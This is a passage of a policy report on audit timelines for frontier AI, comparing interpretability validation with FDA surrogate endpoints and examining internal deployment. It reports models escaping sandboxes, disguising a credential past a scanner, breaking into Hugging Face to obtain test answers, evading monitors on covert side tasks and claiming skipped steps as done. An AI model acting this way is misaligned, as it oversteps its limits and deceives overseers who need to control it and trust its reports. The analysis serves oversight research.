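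But institutions can also act quickly. The US government restricted Fable within weeks of its release. OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases 51 days after proposing them. Anthropic used plain-language readings in its audit of Opus 4.6 before publishing the method. Anthropic's decision-makers and the researchers who develop the tools work at the same company, so slow government can't explain why interpretability findings have had so little visible effect on its releases.

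Automated interpretability plays a small role in release decisions more because its evidence is weak than because time is short. A method that usually misses a planted motivation and sometimes produces false details is a poor basis for either stopping a release or approving one. Giving a committee more time to consider the findings would not make the findings more accurate.

Opus 4.7 is harder to explain this way, because suppressing test recognition and measuring the rise in deception gives a behavioural result that executives can understand without knowing much about activations. Anthropic considered the rise moderately concerning, but had apparently not committed to a level at which it would hold the model back. Without such a commitment, a developer has to weigh a worrying result against the known cost of delay. According to Ball, developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's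 cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

Inside developers, the quality of the evidence and the lack of agreed thresholds seem to matter more than slow procedures. Slow procedures would matter more if an outside body had to accept the evidence. If validating a method takes V months and agreeing on a rule for using it takes G months, the lead time, excluding the first audit, is V + G when the rule-makers wait for validation to finish. If both start together, the lead time is the longer of V and G. With nine months for each, starting together cuts the lead time from 18 months to nine.

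A rule written that early could soon be out of date. Ball warned in June that even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Rule-makers could reduce this risk by setting the error rates a method must achieve instead of naming the tool. They could agree on these rates before any method meets them, but would probably have to revise them after seeing which errors researchers can measure.

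## How drug regulators came to accept surrogate endpoints

Drug regulators want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, but as Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) explains, a trial can take years to show this directly. For decades, regulators have had to decide when to accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes sooner than the outcome and stands in for it, such as the amount of virus in the blood. An interpretability finding used to decide whether to release a model would play a similar role, since nobody can wait to see whether the model causes harm.

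### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate that most later work builds on. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains that a surrogate is valid under this definition if testing whether a drug affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the drug affects the outcome.

Call the treatment group Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T, and write P(T | S) for the pattern of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate result. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns the definition into four conditions that researchers can check in trial data:

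- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition is by far the hardest to meet. Two patients with the same surrogate result must have the same prospects whichever treatment they received, so the drug can't help or harm anyone in a way the surrogate doesn't capture. Almost every drug has side effects, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. Researchers test for it by checking whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate. In a small trial, a surrogate can easily pass this test just because there are too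 few patients.

A surrogate that meets the criteria may still not be the reason patients improve. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a mild form of a disease might produce both a good blood test result and a long life.

### Why correlation within patients is not enough

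Suppose doctors use a blood marker to follow a disease, and patients whose marker clears tend to live longer. In this invented example, a new drug clears the marker in many more patients:

| | Marker clears | Survival if it clears | Survival if it does not | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients without the drug | 40 | 90% | 50% | 66 |
| 100 patients with the drug | 70 | 70% | 40% | 61 |

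In both groups, patients who clear the marker tend to live longer. The drug raises the number who clear it from 40 to 70, but five more patients die with the drug than without it. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The drug might be toxic, and it might also clear the marker in some patients without slowing their disease. Nobody could detect the paradox by studying only the patients who never took the drug.

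Regulators therefore also compare trials. For each trial, statisticians estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, s, and its effect on the outcome, t, then fit a line through the results:

t ≈ a + bs

They summarise the fit with R², the share of the variation in t that the line explains. The closer R² is to 1, the better a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If R² is close to 0, the effect on the surrogate has almost no predictive value, however well the surrogate itself predicts which patients will do well.

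Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that the two kinds of evidence are independent. A surrogate can satisfy Prentice's main condition within every trial even if treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are unrelated across trials, and the reverse can happen too. Noise can also make a good surrogate look weak. In one example, the true R² is 0.6, but imprecise measurements of both effects reduce it to 0.24 unless the analyst corrects for them.

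Comparing trials is slow because each comparison between two treatments adds only one point to the line, even if it includes a thousand patients.

### The arrhythmia drugs

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both drugs in the middle of the decade. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives too.

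The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, compared the drugs with a placebo. The investigators first gave patients the drugs, then randomised those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved in the patients whose survival the trial measured.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989. According to their final report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, where 17 of 665 patients taking it died within the first two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't.

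Extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed them without repairing the damage, and seem to have triggered fatal rhythms in some patients. Finding this out took less than two years because deaths were common and the harm was large.

### HIV viral load

HIV researchers had a surrogate within a few years of the first treatments. In October 1991, the FDA approved didanosine mainly because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) still gives the CD4 count as a standard example of a surrogate.

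Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, predicted illness better. In 1996, John Mellors and colleagues measured it in old blood samples from 180 infected men. Within five years, 8% of the men in the quarter with the lowest viral load had developed AIDS, compared with 62% in the quarter with the highest. The FDA approved the first commercial viral load test that June.

In July 1997, 13 months later, an FDA advisory committee considered pooled results from trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell during the first 24 weeks of treatment were less likely to become sicker or die. The FDA came to accept a reduction in viral load at 24 weeks for provisional approval and lasting suppression at 48 weeks for full approval. It set out these standards in guidance completed in 2002.

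Acceptance was fast partly because advanced HIV progressed quickly. In a trial of ritonavir in people with advanced HIV, 37% of those on placebo had died or developed a new AIDS-related illness after about seven months, compared with 22% of those on the drug. Researchers had also kept blood from earlier studies, so they could run a new test on samples from patients whose outcomes they already knew. Finally, because the virus causes the disease, a drug that removes the virus is much more likely to help than one that removes a symptom.

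### Approval first, confirmation later

The AIDS epidemic also led the FDA to formalise accelerated approval in 1992. For serious conditions without adequate treatment, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials to show that patients benefit (*SurroPilot*, 2026). If the trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

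Accelerated approval gets promising drugs to patients years earlier, but some patients take drugs that don't work. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval. *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care* notes that many cancer drugs stayed in use for years without confirmation, and that a few lost approval after a failed trial.

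### Residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, shows how long acceptance can take when patients live longer. Treatments have improved so much that the older endpoints no longer show quickly whether a new drug is better. More than 90% of newly diagnosed patients respond to the newest treatments, which leaves little room for another drug to improve the response rate. A trial can instead measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. But Landgren and Devlin (2024), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease as an Intermediate Clinical Endpoint for Multiple Myeloma*, estimate that this may take more than eight years after the last patient enrols, on top of at least two years of enrolment.

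Their proposed surrogate was minimal residual disease, or MRD, the small number of cancer cells that remain after treatment. A patient is MRD-negative if a sensitive test finds fewer than about one cancer cell in 100,000 marrow cells.

Landgren and Devlin trace their initiative to 2009. An international group standardised the definition of an MRD-negative response in 2016, and more trials then included the test. In January 2020, the FDA said it wanted a plausible biological reason for the surrogate to work, evidence that it predicted patients' outcomes, and trial evidence that treatment effects on it corresponded to effects on long-term outcomes. The researchers agreed an analysis plan with the FDA before they obtained the data from drug companies and hospitals.

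Sixteen datasets with about 8,000 patients were suitable, but the main analysis used only seven trials, with 4,907 newly diagnosed patients. One other trial in newly diagnosed patients was missing too many test results. The rest involved patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment.

Within the seven trials, MRD-negative patients had 4.7 times the odds of remaining alive and free of progression beyond any given date. The comparison between trials was less certain because it had only eight data points. R² ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 for progression-free survival, depending on the statistical method, and from 0.21 to 0.83 for overall survival, depending on the method and which patients were included. The treatments differed significantly in their effect on MRD in four of the eight comparisons, and they also differed in progression-free survival in all four of these and in overall survival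 in three.

The FDA (2024) ran its own analyses before the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee met on 12 April 2024, and a second research group presented another analysis. Targeted Oncology's *FDA’s ODAC Votes 12 to 0 That MRD Is a Viable End* (2024) reports that the committee voted unanimously to let minimal residual disease (MRD) support accelerated approval in myeloma. The FDA's power to withdraw such approvals seems to have helped. According to Pink Sheet's *Minimal Residual Disease Gains Max US FDA AdComm Support For Myeloma Trials*, people at the meeting repeatedly cited this power as a safeguard that made a new surrogate less risky.

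The FDA published the draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* in January 2026, 21 months after the vote. Under it, a company can run a single randomised trial, use MRD for accelerated approval, and keep following the same patients to see how long they live. The FDA recommends enrolling all patients before anyone analyses the surrogate, so that the early result does not disrupt the later one.

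On 13 August, the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval to a combination containing the new drug iberdomide. In the trial, 41% of patients on the combination became MRD-negative with a complete response, compared with 21% on an established treatment. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes iberdomide, says this was the first approval based on that endpoint for myeloma that has returned or resisted treatment.

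Evidence for the surrogate is weaker in those patients. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 15,304 patients. In newly diagnosed patients, larger effects on MRD went with larger effects on progression-free survival, but the relationship was much weaker and not statistically significant in patients like those in the iberdomide trial. This doesn't show that the surrogate fails for them. *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* found an R² of 0.71 for progression-free survival across 20 comparisons in both kinds of patients. The iberdomide trial has shown that the combination clears more cancer, but it is still collecting the survival data needed to tell whether patients live longer.

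### How long qualification takes

Researchers can also ask the FDA to accept a measurement through its Biomarker Qualification Program, so that companies can use it for a stated purpose without arguing for it again each time. The advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research's *Data driven insights* measured how long the stages took between 2007 and July 2025:

| Stage | FDA target | Median |
|---|---|---|
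| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months |
| Researchers develop a qualification plan | none given | 31 months; 47 for surrogates |
| FDA reviews the plan | 7 months | 14 months |

For a surrogate endpoint, the medians add up to 67 months, or more than five and a half years, and researchers must still submit their full evidence after that. The total is only rough because the medians come from different sets of projects.

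Few biomarker qualification projects have finished. Friends of Cancer Research's *New study shows future biomarker development needs enhancements* counted 61 accepted projects and eight qualified biomarkers, none of them a surrogate endpoint. That changed in December 2025, when the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis (Moser, 2026, *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue*). It was one of three qualifications in two months. The previous one was in 2018, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*.

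A useful measurement can be accepted sooner than these delays suggest. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* says that regulators instead accept many biomarkers through a particular drug's development programme. An AI developer might likewise persuade a regulator to accept an interpretability method for one model long before anyone accepts it for general use.

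### Where the years went

Researchers studying the arrhythmia drugs and HIV did not wait long for patients' outcomes, because many patients died or became sicker within months. A single myeloma trial, however, can take a decade. The myeloma researchers avoided part of that wait by using trials that others had already started, but those trials had to include the test they needed.

The arrhythmia case did not require collecting many trials, because one large trial is enough to show that a surrogate can fail. Accepting a surrogate does take many trials, which the HIV researchers could pool quickly because the tests and outcomes were already available. In myeloma, much of the 15 years before the vote went on standardising the test, agreeing on the analysis and obtaining data from several companies, although this work overlapped with the wait for outcomes.

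Review accounted for a smaller but still substantial share of the total time. The FDA took 21 months to turn the myeloma vote into draft guidance. In the qualification programme, the agency's two reviews took 20 of the 67 months.

If AI agents did the researchers' 47 months of preparation ten times as fast and the reviews still took 20 months, the total would fall from 67 months to 24.7, and review's share of the time would rise from 30% to 81%. At its recent median of eight weeks between releases, OpenAI would release about 13 models in those 24.7 months. If the FDA also met its own review targets, the total would fall to 14.7 months.

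### How far the comparison with AI holds

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to AI products. For example, he asks whether changes to a customer-support assistant that raise its score on an internal test also help more customers. Each change to the product corresponds to a clinical trial. He does not discuss interpretability or catastrophic risk; this report extends the comparison to them.

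For interpretability, the surrogate would be a measurement of a model's internals, and the outcome would be how the model behaves in real use. A probe that is active when a model lies resembles a marker that predicts which patients will die. That evidence is useful, but it comes from within one model. To use the probe to decide whether to release a model, researchers would also need to know whether training that lowers the probe's reading lowers actual deception by a similar amount, across many kinds of training. Interpretability researchers have a fair amount of evidence from within single models, but very little on whether internal measurements and behavior change together across different kinds of training.

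Interpretability researchers could collect the second kind of evidence much faster than doctors can. They can make model organisms whenever they need them and give hundreds of copies different training, while the myeloma researchers had eight comparisons after 15 years. Interpretability researchers could also use old models the way HIV researchers used stored blood. If developers keep the weights of every model they release, along with records of what went wrong in use, researchers can immediately test a new method on models whose problems have since been discovered.

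Model organisms, however, have flaws that researchers planted, so results from them are closer to a drug's results in mice than to its results in patients. Regulators would not accept a surrogate that researchers had tested only in mice. AI developers depend for real outcomes on incidents that occur while their models are in use, which are fortunately much rarer than deaths were among people with advanced HIV.

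The comparison is also weaker because models keep changing, while human biology stays the same from one trial to the next. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a surrogate that works in one group of patients may not work in another. The FDA says it does not know whether the myeloma results apply to treatments made from patients' own engineered immune cells, because the pooled trials included none. A new generation of models may differ from the last at least as much as one class of drug differs from another.

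Models, unlike cancer cells, can also often recognise a test, so a surrogate that holds up in experiments may fail in real use. If developers retrain a model until a reading shows no problem, they may remove the sign of a hidden goal but leave the goal in place, much as the arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra heartbeats without repairing the heart.

Measurement errors can be just as misleading. Schultzberg shows that an AI judge that is more accurate on one version of a product than on another can make a harmful change look helpful. Running more tests then only makes the wrong answer more precise. An agent that reads a model's internals could have the same problem if training changed how readable those internals were.

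Schultzberg also warns that once a company ships every change that scores well, it stops running the experiments that would show whether the score still predicts outcomes. He proposes sending a random share of the approved changes to a full experiment. He also tested his method on 183 past experiments with headlines and images from the website Upworthy. The relationship between score and outcome was so weak that the method approved none of them and sent them all for full testing. AI developers could examine a random sample of the models that pass an interpretability audit much more thoroughly, but they could not responsibly release models that failed the audit just to check whether it was right.

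Accelerated approval may be the most useful part of the precedent. A regulator could let a developer give a limited group of users access to a model based on a promising but unconfirmed method, provided the developer kept testing the method, just as a drug company must run confirmatory trials. This would allow an earlier first decision without treating the method as fully validated. But accelerated approval depends on being able to withdraw a drug before it harms too many people. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded weights or undo an attack the model has already carried out.

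## How internal use shortens the time before first use

Developers often use a new model for their own coding and research weeks or months before they release it publicly. A model that can do harm or help build its successor can do so from the first day of this internal use. An audit that finishes just before public release may therefore come too late.

In the earlier example, the dangerously capable model arrived in July and the validated method in October. If July is the release date and staff start using the model 42 days earlier, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview, first use moves to around 20 May. The time before first use falls from six months to about 4.6, and the validated method arrives 4.4 months late instead of three.

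### The argument against testing only before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it. Someone might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers in pursuit of goals nobody intended. A company can end its customers' misuse by withdrawing the model, but thieves can take the weights for as long as the company stores them. METR wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

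Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, explained why internal use was likely to grow. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The leading company could use it to extend its lead, and might keep some models to itself for as long as it used them.

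Stix and colleagues worried most that scheming models, which covertly pursue their own goals, might work on AI research or even replace safety researchers. Interpretability agents pose this risk because they are also models used internally. A scheming agent could omit a flaw from its report on the next model, so somebody has to audit the agent before relying on its audits.

Both papers were mostly forecasts, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little the public knew about internal use. The forecast that internal use would grow has held up well. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

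### How long models stay inside the company

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced access for selected partners on 7 April.

For other models, outsiders have to infer the dates. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model built for very long tasks had misbehaved during internal use. According to Transformer, at least ten weeks had passed since one of the incidents, so OpenAI was already using the model internally by about 11 May.

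| Model | In internal use by | First customers | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, selected partners only | 42 |
| OpenAI's long-running model | about 11 May | none by 20 July | at least 70, including a pause |

Two models are too few to establish a norm, but even the shorter period is almost twice the 22 days SecureBio had between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's launch.

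### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview's abilities to hold it back from internal coding tools for 24 hours, during which only a small group could test it.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They had an automated auditor look for bad behaviour, then repeated the audit while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to the model. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

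The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but found that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor.

However, the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It says the review missed them because the automated auditor had trouble simulating very long work sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work across the company, and the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

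Rare behaviour also takes many tests to find. In later monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need about 30,000 outputs if it occurs in 0.01% of them, and 1.5 million if it occurs in 0.0002%. Agents could generate that many in parallel, perhaps within the 24 hours. But these figures hold only if the tests resemble real work, which Anthropic found hard to achieve.

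Some of the trouble started during training, too early for a review before internal use to prevent it. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Anthropic says the model used this access only for the task.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited group of staff and monitored their use. The model, which had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, was useful partly because it was persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff giving it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the challenge's instructions were to post them on GitHub,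 a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, while openly explaining what it was doing. OpenAI's existing tests had not anticipated such failures. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, so they could approve every step of a plan that was unacceptable as a whole.

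OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

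OpenAI's next disclosure, on 21 July, was that its models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and fallen on people who weren't even passengers.

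OpenAI at first called the more capable of the models involved "pre-release". It said in its August report that the model mainly responsible was a research model it did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An audit required only at public release, however strict, would never have applied to that model.

These incidents support METR's argument about timing, but they are weaker evidence that an interpretability audit would have helped. The long-running model was pursuing a goal its users had given it, and it did not hide its methods. An audit for hidden goals alone could have passed the model. Auditors would also have had to examine how it behaves when a rule prevents it from finishing a task.

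### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to a wider stage. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of what changes between them:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
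| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever the public gives it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI calls the move from research to internal deployment a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning, partly by replaying records of real internal coding work. They also install the same classifiers that protect the public version. Before external deployment, they review the alerts from internal use, run more tests and, for the most capable models, bring in outside testers.

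OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It also monitors everything its frontier models write and has built a control system that can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level of capability, and during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release them. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking. The new scheme extends reviews before internal use beyond Critical models.

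### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have laws that mention internal use. California's was the only one in effect when Transformer compared them in July, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally".

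That wording puts a decision at the right point, but neither law sets a standard the safeguards must meet. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but these will only check whether developers follow their own plans.

California also requires the largest developers to report on internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The reports go privately to the state's emergency services office, where one adviser reviews them. Mythos Preview reached its first customers in less than half that three-month interval after its first internal use, so a developer could start using a model internally and launch it between two reports. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, believes that none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack as an incident.

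California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. A court can penalise a developer after an incident, but the case does not create a check before internal use.

European law is less clear. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, however, the Act's duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to build its successor might claim that exemption.

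The Act's voluntary code of practice is more specific about testing time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes its advice that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

Governments could also make the problem worse by delaying only public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on an AI forecasting blog, warns against this unless developers also delay development and internal use. Otherwise, a developer can keep using the model to build the next one while outsiders cannot study it.

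### How many days remain for an audit

For Mythos Preview, the time available to auditors depends on whether the gate comes before internal use or before the limited release. If they received the first usable version on 23 February, when the 24-hour review would have begun, they had one day before internal use and 43 days before the limited release.

The table uses the earlier audit estimates of 12 days for a full check and seven days for each fix, along with the European code's 20 business days.

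| Audit | Days | Finishes | Release on 7 April | Internal use on 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 12 | 7 March | 31 days to spare | 11 days late |
| European code's minimum | 28 | 23 March | 15 days to spare | 27 days late |
| One fault | 31 | 26 March | 12 days to spare | 30 days late |
| Two faults, one after the other | 50 | 14 April | 7 days late | 49 days late |

Three of the four audits finish before release, but none finishes before internal use begins. Anthropic could have waited for the 12-day audit and started internal use on 7 March. After the same 42 days of internal use, it would have released the model on 18 April.

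annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes making such a wait compulsory. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. Ten days would have held Mythos Preview until 5 March, slightly too soon for even the shortest audit in the table. Ninety days would have held it until 24 May. A stricter idea from the AI Futures Project would let AI systems assist with AI research only if their training ended at least nine months earlier.

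Under annawang's proposal, the developer could keep training while it waited, so the wait wouldn't give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. But by the end of the wait, the developer may have a newer version that it would rather use. The auditors would then have to compare the two versions or start again.

If the safety decision has to be made during training, auditors have no finished version to examine. They can only examine checkpoints while training continues, or have the developer pause training until they finish. To complete a 12-day audit before Mythos Preview's first internal use, they would have had to start with an earlier checkpoint on 12 February, then check what changed during the audit.

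When a model takes a dangerous action during training, developers may have only hours to respond. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models got around its network restrictions during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only 2.5 hours after detection. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

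Interpretability can help on that timescale if it is already running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system whose first layer is a set of probes on the model's activations. Other models then examine the reasoning and actions behind an alert. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the whole system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its monitoring after that incident, so the replay is a weak test of how the system would handle a new incident. The replay also does not show how much the probes contributed.

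As the safety decision moves earlier, how long an audit takes matters less than whether researchers have finished validating the method. A probe needs no extra days once a training run begins, but its developers must know its error rates before the run starts.

### What only internal use can reveal

OpenAI draws almost the opposite lesson from its long-running model. Because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, it wants developers to put a model into limited use under monitoring to help find out whether it is safe. Anthropic's experience supports this, because its staff found in ordinary work what a dozen checks had missed. Joey KL adds, on the forum LessWrong, that gradual real-world use becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests.

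Internal use could also speed up validation. By the earlier estimate, one developer might need almost five years to collect 29 real flaws, but Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents with one model before its limited release. Many were probably repeats of the same tendency in closely related versions, so they don't count as a few dozen independent flaws. Even so, the incidents involved behaviour that nobody had planted, and researchers could test whether their tools would have predicted it from the model's internals.

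Replaying old work gives developers some of this evidence without letting the new model act on real systems. OpenAI takes past conversations and has the new model write the replies. This has revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release and made it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. OpenAI says developers can also use this method before internal deployment. But replay can't cover work that earlier models couldn't do, because nobody has records of it, and Anthropic's replay of a week of coding requests did not expose the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview.

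Learning from internal use is easiest to justify when few people have access, monitors can stop the model, and its mistakes can be reversed. OpenAI's long-running model came closer to meeting these conditions than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to widespread internal use after one day. Even with few users, OpenAI's model put results on a public website, where other participants copied its approach before OpenAI could take the results down.

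Monitored use is also much better at revealing a reckless model than a deceptive one. A model that is hiding a goal has a strong reason to behave well while staff are watching, so months without an incident would be little evidence that it is safe. Developers need interpretability most for detecting hidden goals, and internal use supplies the fewest cases of them. It would be sensible to require a short audit with already validated tools before a small group starts using the model, then a full audit before the rest of the company does. For Mythos Preview, a 12-day full audit could have run while a small group used the model, delaying wider use by less than two weeks.

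## How many months takeoff models leave

The six-month window in the earlier examples was invented. To estimate how long the real window might be, forecasters use takeoff models, which describe how quickly AI could go from doing AI research well to far surpassing people. The window is the number of months between two milestones, when AI can do interpretability research and when AI is dangerously capable. The main models include neither milestone, so the reader has to pick the closest substitutes, and the length of the window depends heavily on which ones they pick.

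### Choosing the milestones

The best-known milestones come from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which supports AI 2027, a scenario about a company that automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works. They define four levels of AI:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.
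- A superhuman researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent researcher is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median.
- A superintelligence has a similar lead over the best people at every cognitive task.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Taking that date as given, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated median dates of July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028 for the other three. The months between those dates are:

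| Window opens with | Closes with superhuman researcher | Closes with superintelligent researcher | Closes with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Superhuman researcher | 0 | 4 | 9 |

A reader could therefore get anything from zero to 13 months from one forecast. The milestone to count from depends on the kind of interpretability work. A superhuman coder would probably be enough for work that a program can score, such as improving sparse autoencoders. Open-ended questions would require better judgment. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but drew unsound conclusions, so the superhuman researcher is the safer starting point for those questions.

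It is harder to decide when the window closes, because a model can be dangerous long before it is superintelligent. If GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill already makes it dangerous, and interpretability needs agents with sound research judgment, the dangerous model may have come before those agents. The window is also zero if one system reaches both milestones at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

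These models follow the best system inside the leading company, so their windows already end at internal use and we don't need to subtract more time for it. The windows also begin at internal use, which puts everyone outside the company at a disadvantage. If outside researchers had to wait 42 days for the new agents, as the first customers did for Claude Mythos Preview, they would lose about a third of a four-month window.

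### How the AI 2027 forecast turns years into months

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no increase in computing power for training. They then estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI at that level than without it.

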